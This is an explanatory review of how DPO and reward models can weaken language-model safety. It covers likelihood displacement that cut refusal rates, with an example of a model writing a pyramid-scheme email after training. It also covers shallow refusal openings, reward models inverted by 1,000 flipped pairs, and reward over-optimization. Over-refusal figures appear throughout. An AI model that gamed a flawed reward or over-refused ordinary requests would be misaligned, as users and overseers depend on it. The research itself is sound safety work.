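A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, its unembedding, $W$. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. To separate a chosen token from a rejected one, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Any other token $z$ gains or loses according to how well its own unembedding lines up with that direction:

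$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle + \text{a term that is the same for every such } z$$

A toy example with one number per word shows how Yes can become more likely. Let the unembeddings be 3 for Never, 2 for No and −2 for Yes, so that Never is a stronger form of No. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves $h$ in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, away from negative words in general. If the model starts at 80% No, 10% Never and 10% Yes, moving $h$ half a unit in this direction gives about 50% No, 4% Never and 46% Yes. The loss still improves, because it depends only on how likely No is relative to Never, and that ratio has risen from 8 to 13.

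The same thing can happen in real models, whose unembeddings have thousands of dimensions. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for No and Never has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for No and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Training on this pair therefore moves $h$ mostly at right angles to the vector for No. Razin and colleagues also prove that in this one-word setting the chosen word never loses probability if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change.

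For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues combine them into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the dot product of $H_w$ and $H_l$ minus the dot product of $H_w$ with itself. Suppose $H_w$ is (2, 1), so its dot product with itself is 5. If $H_l$ is (2, 2), the dot product of the two is 6 and the score is +1. If $H_l$ is (−1, 2), the dot product is 0 and the score is −5. Training on the pair with the higher score should cause more displacement.

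The CHES score depends on the model as well as the text, and computing it takes one pass through the data without any training. It simplifies the exact formula by setting the coefficient for every pair of positions to one, although only about 69% of the coefficients are positive in practice. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the score on two general preference datasets. They trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs with low, medium and high scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

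### The refusal experiment

For the safety test, Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and used 85% of them for training. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the model itself, and SORRY-Bench's judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They treated a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a general reward model to choose between answers with the same label. Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

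After one pass of DPO at a beta of 0.1, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. In one preference pair, both answers refused, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but the Llama model wrote the email after training.

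The model being trained wrote these answers, so a mismatch with another model's style cannot explain the result. Razin and colleagues also trained only on pairs of two refusals and only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusals fell in both cases, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues' DPO model became much safer once they removed pairs with equal safety labels.

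Razin and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Filtering kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using averages instead of sums so that long responses would not distort the ranking.
- A supervised term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, added to the DPO loss rewards the model directly for making the chosen response more likely.
- Human-labelled answers from a varied set of models replaced the model's own, with a refusal chosen and a non-refusal rejected for every prompt.

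| Training | Change in chosen responses' log-probability, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the supervised term |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering worked best of the first three even though the chosen refusals still became far less likely. The probability they lost must have gone mostly to other refusals. A developer who tracks only the chosen responses' log-probability therefore can't tell benign from catastrophic displacement, and has to sample answers and check them.

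The comparison has some weaknesses. The filtered run used only five percent of the training pairs, fewer than 20, so it involved much less training. That could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Razin and colleagues picked the largest learning rate at which the loss still improved for each dataset. This rate was five times higher for the model's own answers than for the human-labelled ones, which may have made the collapse worse.

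### Displacement without a loss of safety

Displacement does not usually ruin safety training. Razin and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they note that many successful models used DPO. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned models from eight families on Alpaca and then aligned them on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. DPO and SafeDPO were among the best methods at avoiding harmful answers, even though the chosen responses became much less probable in the model where the researchers tracked this. However, models trained with these methods over-refused more and gave worse answers to ordinary requests.

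The difference probably comes from the preference pairs. Many pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so training the model away from the rejected answer also trains it away from harm, and the probability that answer loses tends to go to other cautious answers. That would also explain the over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss, also called Suan, with a separate penalty on each response that drifts from its reference probability. Training with this loss came close to DPO on harmful prompts and led to fewer refusals of harmless ones.

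Several other papers modify the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses roughly constant, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected response depending on the pair's current probabilities. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and reports better results on general preference data from changing how the model trains on them. It is too early to say which method works best, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for the number of tests.

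### A better loss with the harmful answer still on top

DPO can also fail without any displacement. The chosen response gains probability and the loss improves, but the model still gives the rejected response more often. Suppose a model has two answers to a prompt, a harmful one with a probability of 90% and a refusal with 10%. Training at a beta of 0.1 would change the loss as follows:

| Harmful answer | Refusal | DPO loss |
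|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.628 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.589 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.497 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.410 |

In the second row, the refusal is three times as likely as before, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. The pair would count as learned under any check based on the loss or on implicit rewards, but the model still answers harmfully 70% of the time.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a theory on this case. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the approach that PPO implements. They argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the ideal model gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one, which requires

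$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \;>\; -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the left side is −2.2, so the refusal's reward must be at least 0.22 higher than the harmful answer's, which corresponds to raters preferring the refusal 55% of the time. If the gap is smaller, even the ideal model mostly gives the harmful answer.

The word "equivalence" is too strong here. If the labels reflect real disagreement in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal model whether or not the condition holds. If every rater agrees, DPO has no finite optimum in either case and keeps increasing the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. In practice, it still matters that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, because a model can improve a lot on a bad reference and still be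 bad.

Yang and colleagues also argue that training can get stuck in this state, because the weight on each correction shrinks as the model improves. The effect is small in the example, where the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time the two answers become equally likely. It can be much larger for long responses, because the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses can be far apart. In Yang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of that difference was about 47. If the chosen response's log-probability starts 47 below the rejected one's, the weight falls to 0.009 by the time the two are equal.

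With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a general preference dataset, 45.5% of the pairs violated the condition. Length probably accounts for part of that figure, since longer responses have lower probabilities regardless of quality. To test the effect of a worse reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data and then aligned it on the rest. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but not harm. DPO's win rate was 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization, which requires a larger gap for responses to which the reference model assigns a low probability.

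### Refusals depend on the first few words

Displacement is more dangerous for refusals than for most kinds of answer because a refusal often depends on its opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that, on harmful answers, aligned models differed from their unaligned base models mostly in the first few tokens.

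How an answer begins largely determines whether the rest is harmful. An unaligned Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Qi and colleagues conclude that alignment can make refusal openings likely while leaving the probabilities of later tokens almost unchanged. This is not specific to offline methods, since Llama-2-7B-Chat also went through online reinforcement learning. If preference training makes the usual refusal openings less likely, the model may be unlikely to refuse later in the answer.

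### Dual-objective training

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace part of the problem to DPO's use of one weight both to make the refusal more likely and to make the harmful answer less likely. Suppose beta is 0.5 and training has pushed the harmful answer's log-ratio to −10 while the refusal's is still 0. The weight is then 0.007, so training on that pair has almost stopped, although the refusal is no more likely than it was at the start.

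Their loss, called DOOR, separates the two jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big( -\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, \text{start of } y_h) \;-\; \tfrac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h_\theta(x, y_h)\big) \Big)$$

Here $y_s$ is the refusal, $y_h$ is the harmful answer, and $h_\theta$ is again the log-ratio. The first part is supervised training on refusals, which teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The second part lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Its gradient shrinks as that answer becomes rare, but the first part's does not. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". Both versions also train on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities.

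The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns of figures are harm rates.

| Training | After a harmful opening | Adversarial prompts, set A | Adversarial prompts, set B | Adversarial conversations | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Supervised, on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
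| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Supervised training on refusals accounts for most of the improvement after a harmful opening. The other half of the loss helps more on the two sets of adversarial prompts. No method helped much in long adversarial conversations. Zhao and colleagues present the last column as over-refusal, but the rates are close to 44%, the share of unsafe prompts in the full XSTest set, so they may include correct refusals. The table also has no harm rate for direct requests.

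DPO made safe responses less likely than they had been in the original model, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, though here the likelihood was measured after a harmful opening. DPO also mostly affected the first few tokens, while training on refusals that follow a harmful opening affected later tokens too.

### Balanced DPO

Balanced DPO, from *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a different diagnosis. Models may overfit when they find one response in a pair much easier to understand than the other. The paper measures understanding by mutual information, $I(x,y)$, which is how much reading the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the response. Balanced DPO then multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by separate weights:

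$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\, I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The experiments set $\alpha$ to 1.5. At that value, if the chosen response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the chosen response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall size of each correction the same as in ordinary DPO.

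The experiments used 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows harm rates on StrongREJECT, a set of direct harmful requests, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.5% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 52.9% | 29.7% | 27.8% | 26.5% |

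Balanced DPO had the lowest rate on all three models, though only by a small margin on Mistral. The paper reports no over-refusal rates, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones.

The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for the method. When the researchers split the data in half, Mistral's safety score on StrongREJECT was only 1.3 points higher after training on the half with more balanced pairs than after training on the other half. On Qwen, the weights without the extra factor lowered the harm rate only from 16.0% to 14.7%.

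On unsafe prompts, the models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe response, so Balanced DPO puts less weight on making refusals more likely and more weight on making harmful answers less likely. This is also the opposite of what dual-objective training does. Likelihood displacement should then make the chosen refusals lose more probability. The harm rate still fell, perhaps because every unsafe prompt in the data had one safe and one unsafe response.

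## Errors in reward models and preference labels

Training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers makes a model safer only if the safe answer is labeled "chosen" and the model learns to tell the two apart by their safety. This can fail in three ways. The label can be wrong. The reward model that supplied it can be unreliable on answers unlike its training data. Even when every label is correct, the chosen answers can share a superficial feature, such as writing style, that is easier to learn than safety.

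### How errors enter a fixed dataset

DPO trains on every preference label as if it were correct, including a rater's mistakes. If the rater marks harmful instructions as chosen and a refusal as rejected, each pass through the data makes the instructions more likely relative to the refusal. A reward model's errors enter the dataset when a developer uses its scores to build it, for example by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several sampled answers. In QRPO, these errors produce wrong ranks, and a harmful answer that ranks too high gets a target above its old probability. The choice of who writes the answers introduces superficial cues. If GPT-4o writes all the chosen answers and a small model writes all the rejected ones, any feature found only in GPT-4o's answers predicts the label.

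Offline training has no step that would reveal errors in its preference labels. Suppose a wrong label makes a model more likely to explain how to forge a prescription. The model generates no answers during training, so nothing scores the new behavior, and the next pass over the data repeats the same pair with the same label. Online training would sample the forgery instructions and give them a low score if the reward model identifies them as harmful. Otherwise, it would reinforce them.

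### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Raters mislabel answers out of inexperience, inattention, personal bias or confusion about the context, and occasionally on purpose, according to *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Careless mistakes do different damage from biased ones because they fall on both sides. They shrink the reward gap that the labels imply but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The table assumes a reference model that answers harmfully 40% of the time, a true reward gap of 2 in favor of the safe answer, and a beta of 0.1.

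| Labels flipped at random | Labels that favor the safe answer | Implied reward gap | Ideal harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.0 | about 1 in 700 million |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 | 0.1% |
| 45% | 54% | 0.15 | 13% |

If raters are biased toward detail over caution on some topic, harmful answers on that topic score higher than safe ones, and the ideal model gives them more often than the reference model does.

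Training on a limited dataset does worse than this ideal because a language model can memorize individual labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) flipped preference labels at random and trained two models from the same starting network. DPO's implicit reward could fit all of the random labels, while a separate reward model stayed at chance, which is the better result because there was nothing to learn.

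Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give each pair a correction term, $\xi$, that can explain away a suspicious label:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(z + \xi)$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two rewards, and the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda|\xi|$ so that most corrections stay at zero. Solving for the best $\xi$ shows that the method caps the weight of every pair at $\lambda$. In ordinary DPO, a pair that the model confidently ranks opposite to its label gets a weight close to 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, its weight can't exceed 0.3, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training. The cap also applies to correct labels on prompts where the model still strongly favours the harmful answer, so it slows the changes that safety training needs most. However, in Alami and colleagues' comparison of offline losses, the version of DPO that allows for wrong labels left fewer harmful answers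 than ordinary DPO.

Some contradictory labels come from real disagreement rather than mistakes. Two careful raters can differ on whether a vague answer to a dangerous question is worse than a blunt refusal. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this disagreement because it predicts how often people will prefer each answer. But a dataset with one label per pair doesn't record that frequency, so a pair that 60% of raters would order one way looks the same as a pair on which everyone agrees.

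This also makes it hard to audit a public dataset by training a reward model on it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on two widely used sets of safety preferences. On 512 held-out pairs from each set, the models agreed with the recorded label 63% of the time for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 69% of the time for BeaverTails. Poor reward models would explain these figures, but so would disagreement among raters. If individual raters match the majority view 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority will match only 70% of their labels. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would need several independent ratings of each pair, with clear cases of harm counted separately from borderline ones.

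### Why a model learns safety best from its own answers

The clearest evidence on superficial cues comes from *More is Less*. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO with a beta of 0.1 on 10,000 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, using seven sources of paired answers. For three sources, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool generated by the model being trained, by all six models, or by eleven models including GPT-4o and four larger open ones. Another three always paired a chosen answer from outside the model with a rejected answer from the model itself. The last source was the dataset's original human-labeled pairs.

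The table gives the share of answers to 100 harmful requests that GPT-4o, as judge, gave the worst harmfulness score.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, ranked by reward model | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| Eleven models, ranked | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
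| Original pairs, human labels | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Six models, ranked | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model chosen, own rejected | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Human-preferred chosen, own rejected | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

Preference pairs made only from the model's own answers gave the lowest harm rate on all six models, though sometimes by only two or three answers in 100. Pairing the model's answers with GPT-4o's made the average harm rate nearly four times as high. The problem seems specific to safety, because when Wang and colleagues built pairs from general prompts in the same seven ways, each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks varied by at most two points.

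The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but stayed fairly high and declined slowly when the model's own ranked answers were used. A small change in style is enough to cause such a fast drop. Suppose both answers are 200 tokens long, and training raises the log-probability of each token in GPT-4o's answer by 0.15 and lowers that of each token in the model's own answer by the same amount. The gap between the log-ratios is then 60, so at a beta of 0.1 the implicit rewards differ by 6. The loss is 0.002, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.002. Training on that pair has practically stopped, whether or not the model has learned anything about harm.

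Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers, to see how easy they were to tell apart. It scored nearly all GPT-4o answers close to 1 and nearly all of the model's own answers close to 0. When the model had written both answers, the scores overlapped. Across all six models, harm rates were lowest when the classifier separated the answers moderately well. If it separated them too easily, the model could rely on style, and if it could barely separate them, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety.

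It is less clear what the cue is. Wang and colleagues took one set of pairs with human-preferred answers, which had led to a 51% harm rate, and removed three possible cues in turn. The harm rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after removing formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. None of the three cues explains the result by itself.

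Wrong labels, rather than unfamiliar answers, may explain much of the gap in harm rates between sources. In the three worst sources, the model's own answer is always labeled as rejected, even when it is a good refusal. Training on those pairs pushes the model away from its own refusals, and nobody checked whether the outside answer was safer. The three sources ranked by a reward model largely avoid this problem, so they allow a fairer test of where answers should come from. Their average harm rates range only from 14% to 28%. Adding GPT-4o and the larger models to the pool of six also lowered the rate from 28% to 22%, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar answers are the main problem.

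The judge's scoring may also have inflated some of the rates. In the paper's example of a request for a hacking script, three answers got the worst score even though they contained no code, only a description of what such a script should do.

It still makes sense that self-generated answers have an advantage. When one model writes both answers, the label can't be predicted from its style, only from the content. The rejected answer is also something the model might say to a user. But self-generated pairs can backfire, as in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where the models were already fairly safe and most pairs consisted of two refusals. Wang and colleagues started from less safe models and paired the best of several answers with the worst, which probably gave them many more pairs with a real difference in safety.

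### How well reward models recognize harm

Ranking a model's own answers works only if the reward model can spot the harmful ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a reward model four answers to each prompt, only one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%. On 450 safety prompts, the 21 leading models scored between 88% and 97%. The best of them scored only 66% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions. A reward model that is right 97% of the time would still mislabel about 300 of 10,000 pairs if the dataset were as difficult as the benchmark.

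A high safety score can also be misleading. Each safety item has one answer that refuses the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always favored refusals would get a perfect score. Some reward models come close to doing that. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), small reward models built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2 favored the right answer 97% to nearly 100% of the time on XSTest prompts that call for a refusal, but only 3% to 8% of the time on safe prompts that merely sound alarming. Training on a dataset ranked by such a model would cause over-refusal. The model might also reward an answer that apologizes and then gives the dangerous information.

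The scores also depend on wording. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) changed the form of answers with known preferences and measured how much confidence 26 reward models lost in the right choice. On ordinary chat, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did the same to 20. Typing mistakes, irrelevant web links and similar noise in the prompt generally had less effect. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 and gets 97% on safety, was among the models most affected by translation. Confidence also dropped easily on safety questions but hardly changed on mathematics and code.

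Tests of average performance like these can miss the errors that matter for a particular reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore use the reward model to find its own failures. A language model that already follows the preferences writes an answer token by token, choosing likely words that the reward model scores low. Many of these answers are good, but the reward model ranks them below bad ones. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences. Random edits and prompts to a larger model also found overrated bad answers, but rarely underrated good ones.

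Pathmanathan and Huang added correctly labelled versions of these failures to the training data, which made it about 10% larger, and retrained the reward model. On average, its accuracy fell less when answers contained padding, repetition or misspelled harmful words, but it didn't improve when harmful words were capitalized. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. They also sampled pairs of answers from a language model, ranked them with each version of the reward model and used the rankings for DPO. The retrained version led to answers that Gemini rated slightly less harmful, but that were also less varied.

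A reward model's benchmark score is a better guide for building offline datasets than for online training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, none of which measured harm, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results. Developers choose answers for preference pairs in much the same way. In online training with PPO, reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave similar results, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different line of models than the language model in training.

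### A thousand inverted pairs

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, showed how little bad data it takes to reverse a strong reward model's preferences. They took two Skywork reward models already trained on 26 million preference pairs and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was marked as chosen. For comparison, they trained the corresponding language models on the same data, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers alone.

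The test used 799 new pairs, written by a different model, on eight subjects that also included law, careers, sports and home safety. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model favored the harmful answer.

| Model | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama language model, supervised | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
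| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen language model, supervised | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

The paper also gives a slightly lower figure, 95.5%, for the Llama reward model after financial training. By either figure, the reward models changed far more than the language models did. The comparison is somewhat inexact because a language model doesn't output a score. Puri and Prakash instead used its average log-probability per token, which also reflects style and favored the harmful answer in about a quarter of pairs even before training.

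A model that favors harmful text does not necessarily write it. The DPO-trained language models gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to general open-ended questions, while the supervised models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. But a reward model can do damage through its rankings alone. If a developer used one of the inverted models to label a dataset of advice, most of the labels would be reversed, and DPO would train on them as if they were correct.

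Developers might miss the problem if they relied on a standard benchmark. The Llama reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training. The latter is slightly above the 89.5% that Claude Opus 4 scored as a judge in Malik and colleagues' tests. The preference for harm was also weaker outside practical advice. On pairs of answers to eight general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama reward model favored the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

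Even training on harmless data made the reward model worse at distinguishing safe answers from harmful ones. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained it on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice in which the more polite answer was the chosen one. Safe answers had outscored harmful ones by an average of 37 points before this training, but they did so by only 3 points afterward. The reward model now scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of the medical ones. The angle between its internal representations of safe and harmful answers fell from about 28 degrees to 4. Training on harmful preferences had the same effect, but it also turned the representations of harmful answers toward the direction that the final layer scores as high reward. Anyone who adapts a reward model to a narrow purpose should therefore test its safety again, even if the new data is harmless.

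### Explicit and implicit rewards

DPO avoids a separate reward model, but its implicit reward also has errors. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same general preference data, starting from the same six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit one adds up the log-ratios of the individual tokens.

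When Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the test answers, explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones, but implicit models did as well or better when the test switched to mathematics and code. The implicit models' weakness is therefore a heavier reliance on particular words, not a general inability to handle new data. Two answers with the same meaning can have nearly the same internal representation, in which case raising the explicit reward of one also raises that of the other. Raising the implicit reward of an answer makes its specific tokens more likely, which may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

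An older explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve, in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it never produced a correct route. This suggests that a model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them.

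This matters more for DPO than for most uses of a reward model, because the implicit reward and the model's behavior come from the same probabilities. If training lowers the reward of a harmful answer in one wording but not in another, the model can still give the answer in the second wording.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on newly generated answers. They used small Pythia models and about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a larger reward model standing in for true human preferences. For each test prompt, they sampled between 2 and 16 answers and tested how well each reward identified the best and the worst. The explicit reward model was more accurate at every setting, although both had learned from the same pairs. It also better estimated how strongly people would prefer one answer to another.

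They conclude that part of the advantage of iterative DPO comes from its explicit reward model and not from fresh answers alone. To bring that advantage to offline training, they train an explicit reward model on the fixed pairs and use its estimated probability, $\hat p$, to soften each label:

$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\hat p$ at 0.6, the training target is an 80% preference for the chosen answer instead of 100%. If the reward model gives the label a low probability of being correct, with $\hat p$ at 0.1, the target falls to 55%. The method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), beat the model before alignment in 82.7% of comparisons, compared with 78.6% for ordinary DPO and 84.3% for iterative DPO. Softening the labels with an implicit reward worked less well. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative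 DPO, which seems generous, since iterative DPO also beat the dataset's chosen answers more often (61% against 53%). Iterative DPO took 2.7 hours to train, however, while DP3O took under 1.6.

### Over-optimization offline and online

Every method that trains on an imperfect reward risks over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. The classic case is online training, where the model keeps producing new kinds of answers. Some are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model will overrate a few of those. The next update makes the overrated answers more common, so an error that would affect one pair in a fixed dataset can come to shape most of the model's answers. The penalty for departing from the reference model slows this but often doesn't prevent it.

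Offline methods have no reward model to exploit, yet they show a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta. As the models moved further from the reference model, GPT-4's preference for their summaries first rose and then fell. A formula from earlier work on online training fitted the results well:

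$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, $R$ is the quality of the answers, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. $R$ peaks when $d$ is about 37% of the value at which $R$ falls back to zero.

At low betas, the largest models often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO over-optimized less than DPO and SLiC, and the smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer can't use them to find the point of best performance. The experiment didn't measure harm, but its results are a good reason to sample and check answers at several points during training.

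Whether online or offline training suffers more depends on the quality of the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which both over-optimized but offline training deteriorated more. Zhang and colleagues found that the order can reverse when labels are wrong. They flipped some of the training labels at random and measured how often each model's answers beat those of the model before alignment. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds, sampling eight answers to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst according to a reward model trained on the same faulty labels.

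| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 82.7% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With correct labels, training on fresh answers helped iterative DPO beat offline DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO was barely ahead. With 45% flipped, offline DPO learned almost nothing and left the model about as good as before, while iterative DPO made the model much worse, and it kept getting worse in every round. This happened even though 55% of the labels were still correct. The reward model had probably learned an accidental pattern from a small and very noisy dataset, then applied it to every prompt when choosing the best and worst of eight answers. Few real datasets are that noisy overall, but labels on a contentious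 or rarely covered topic could be.

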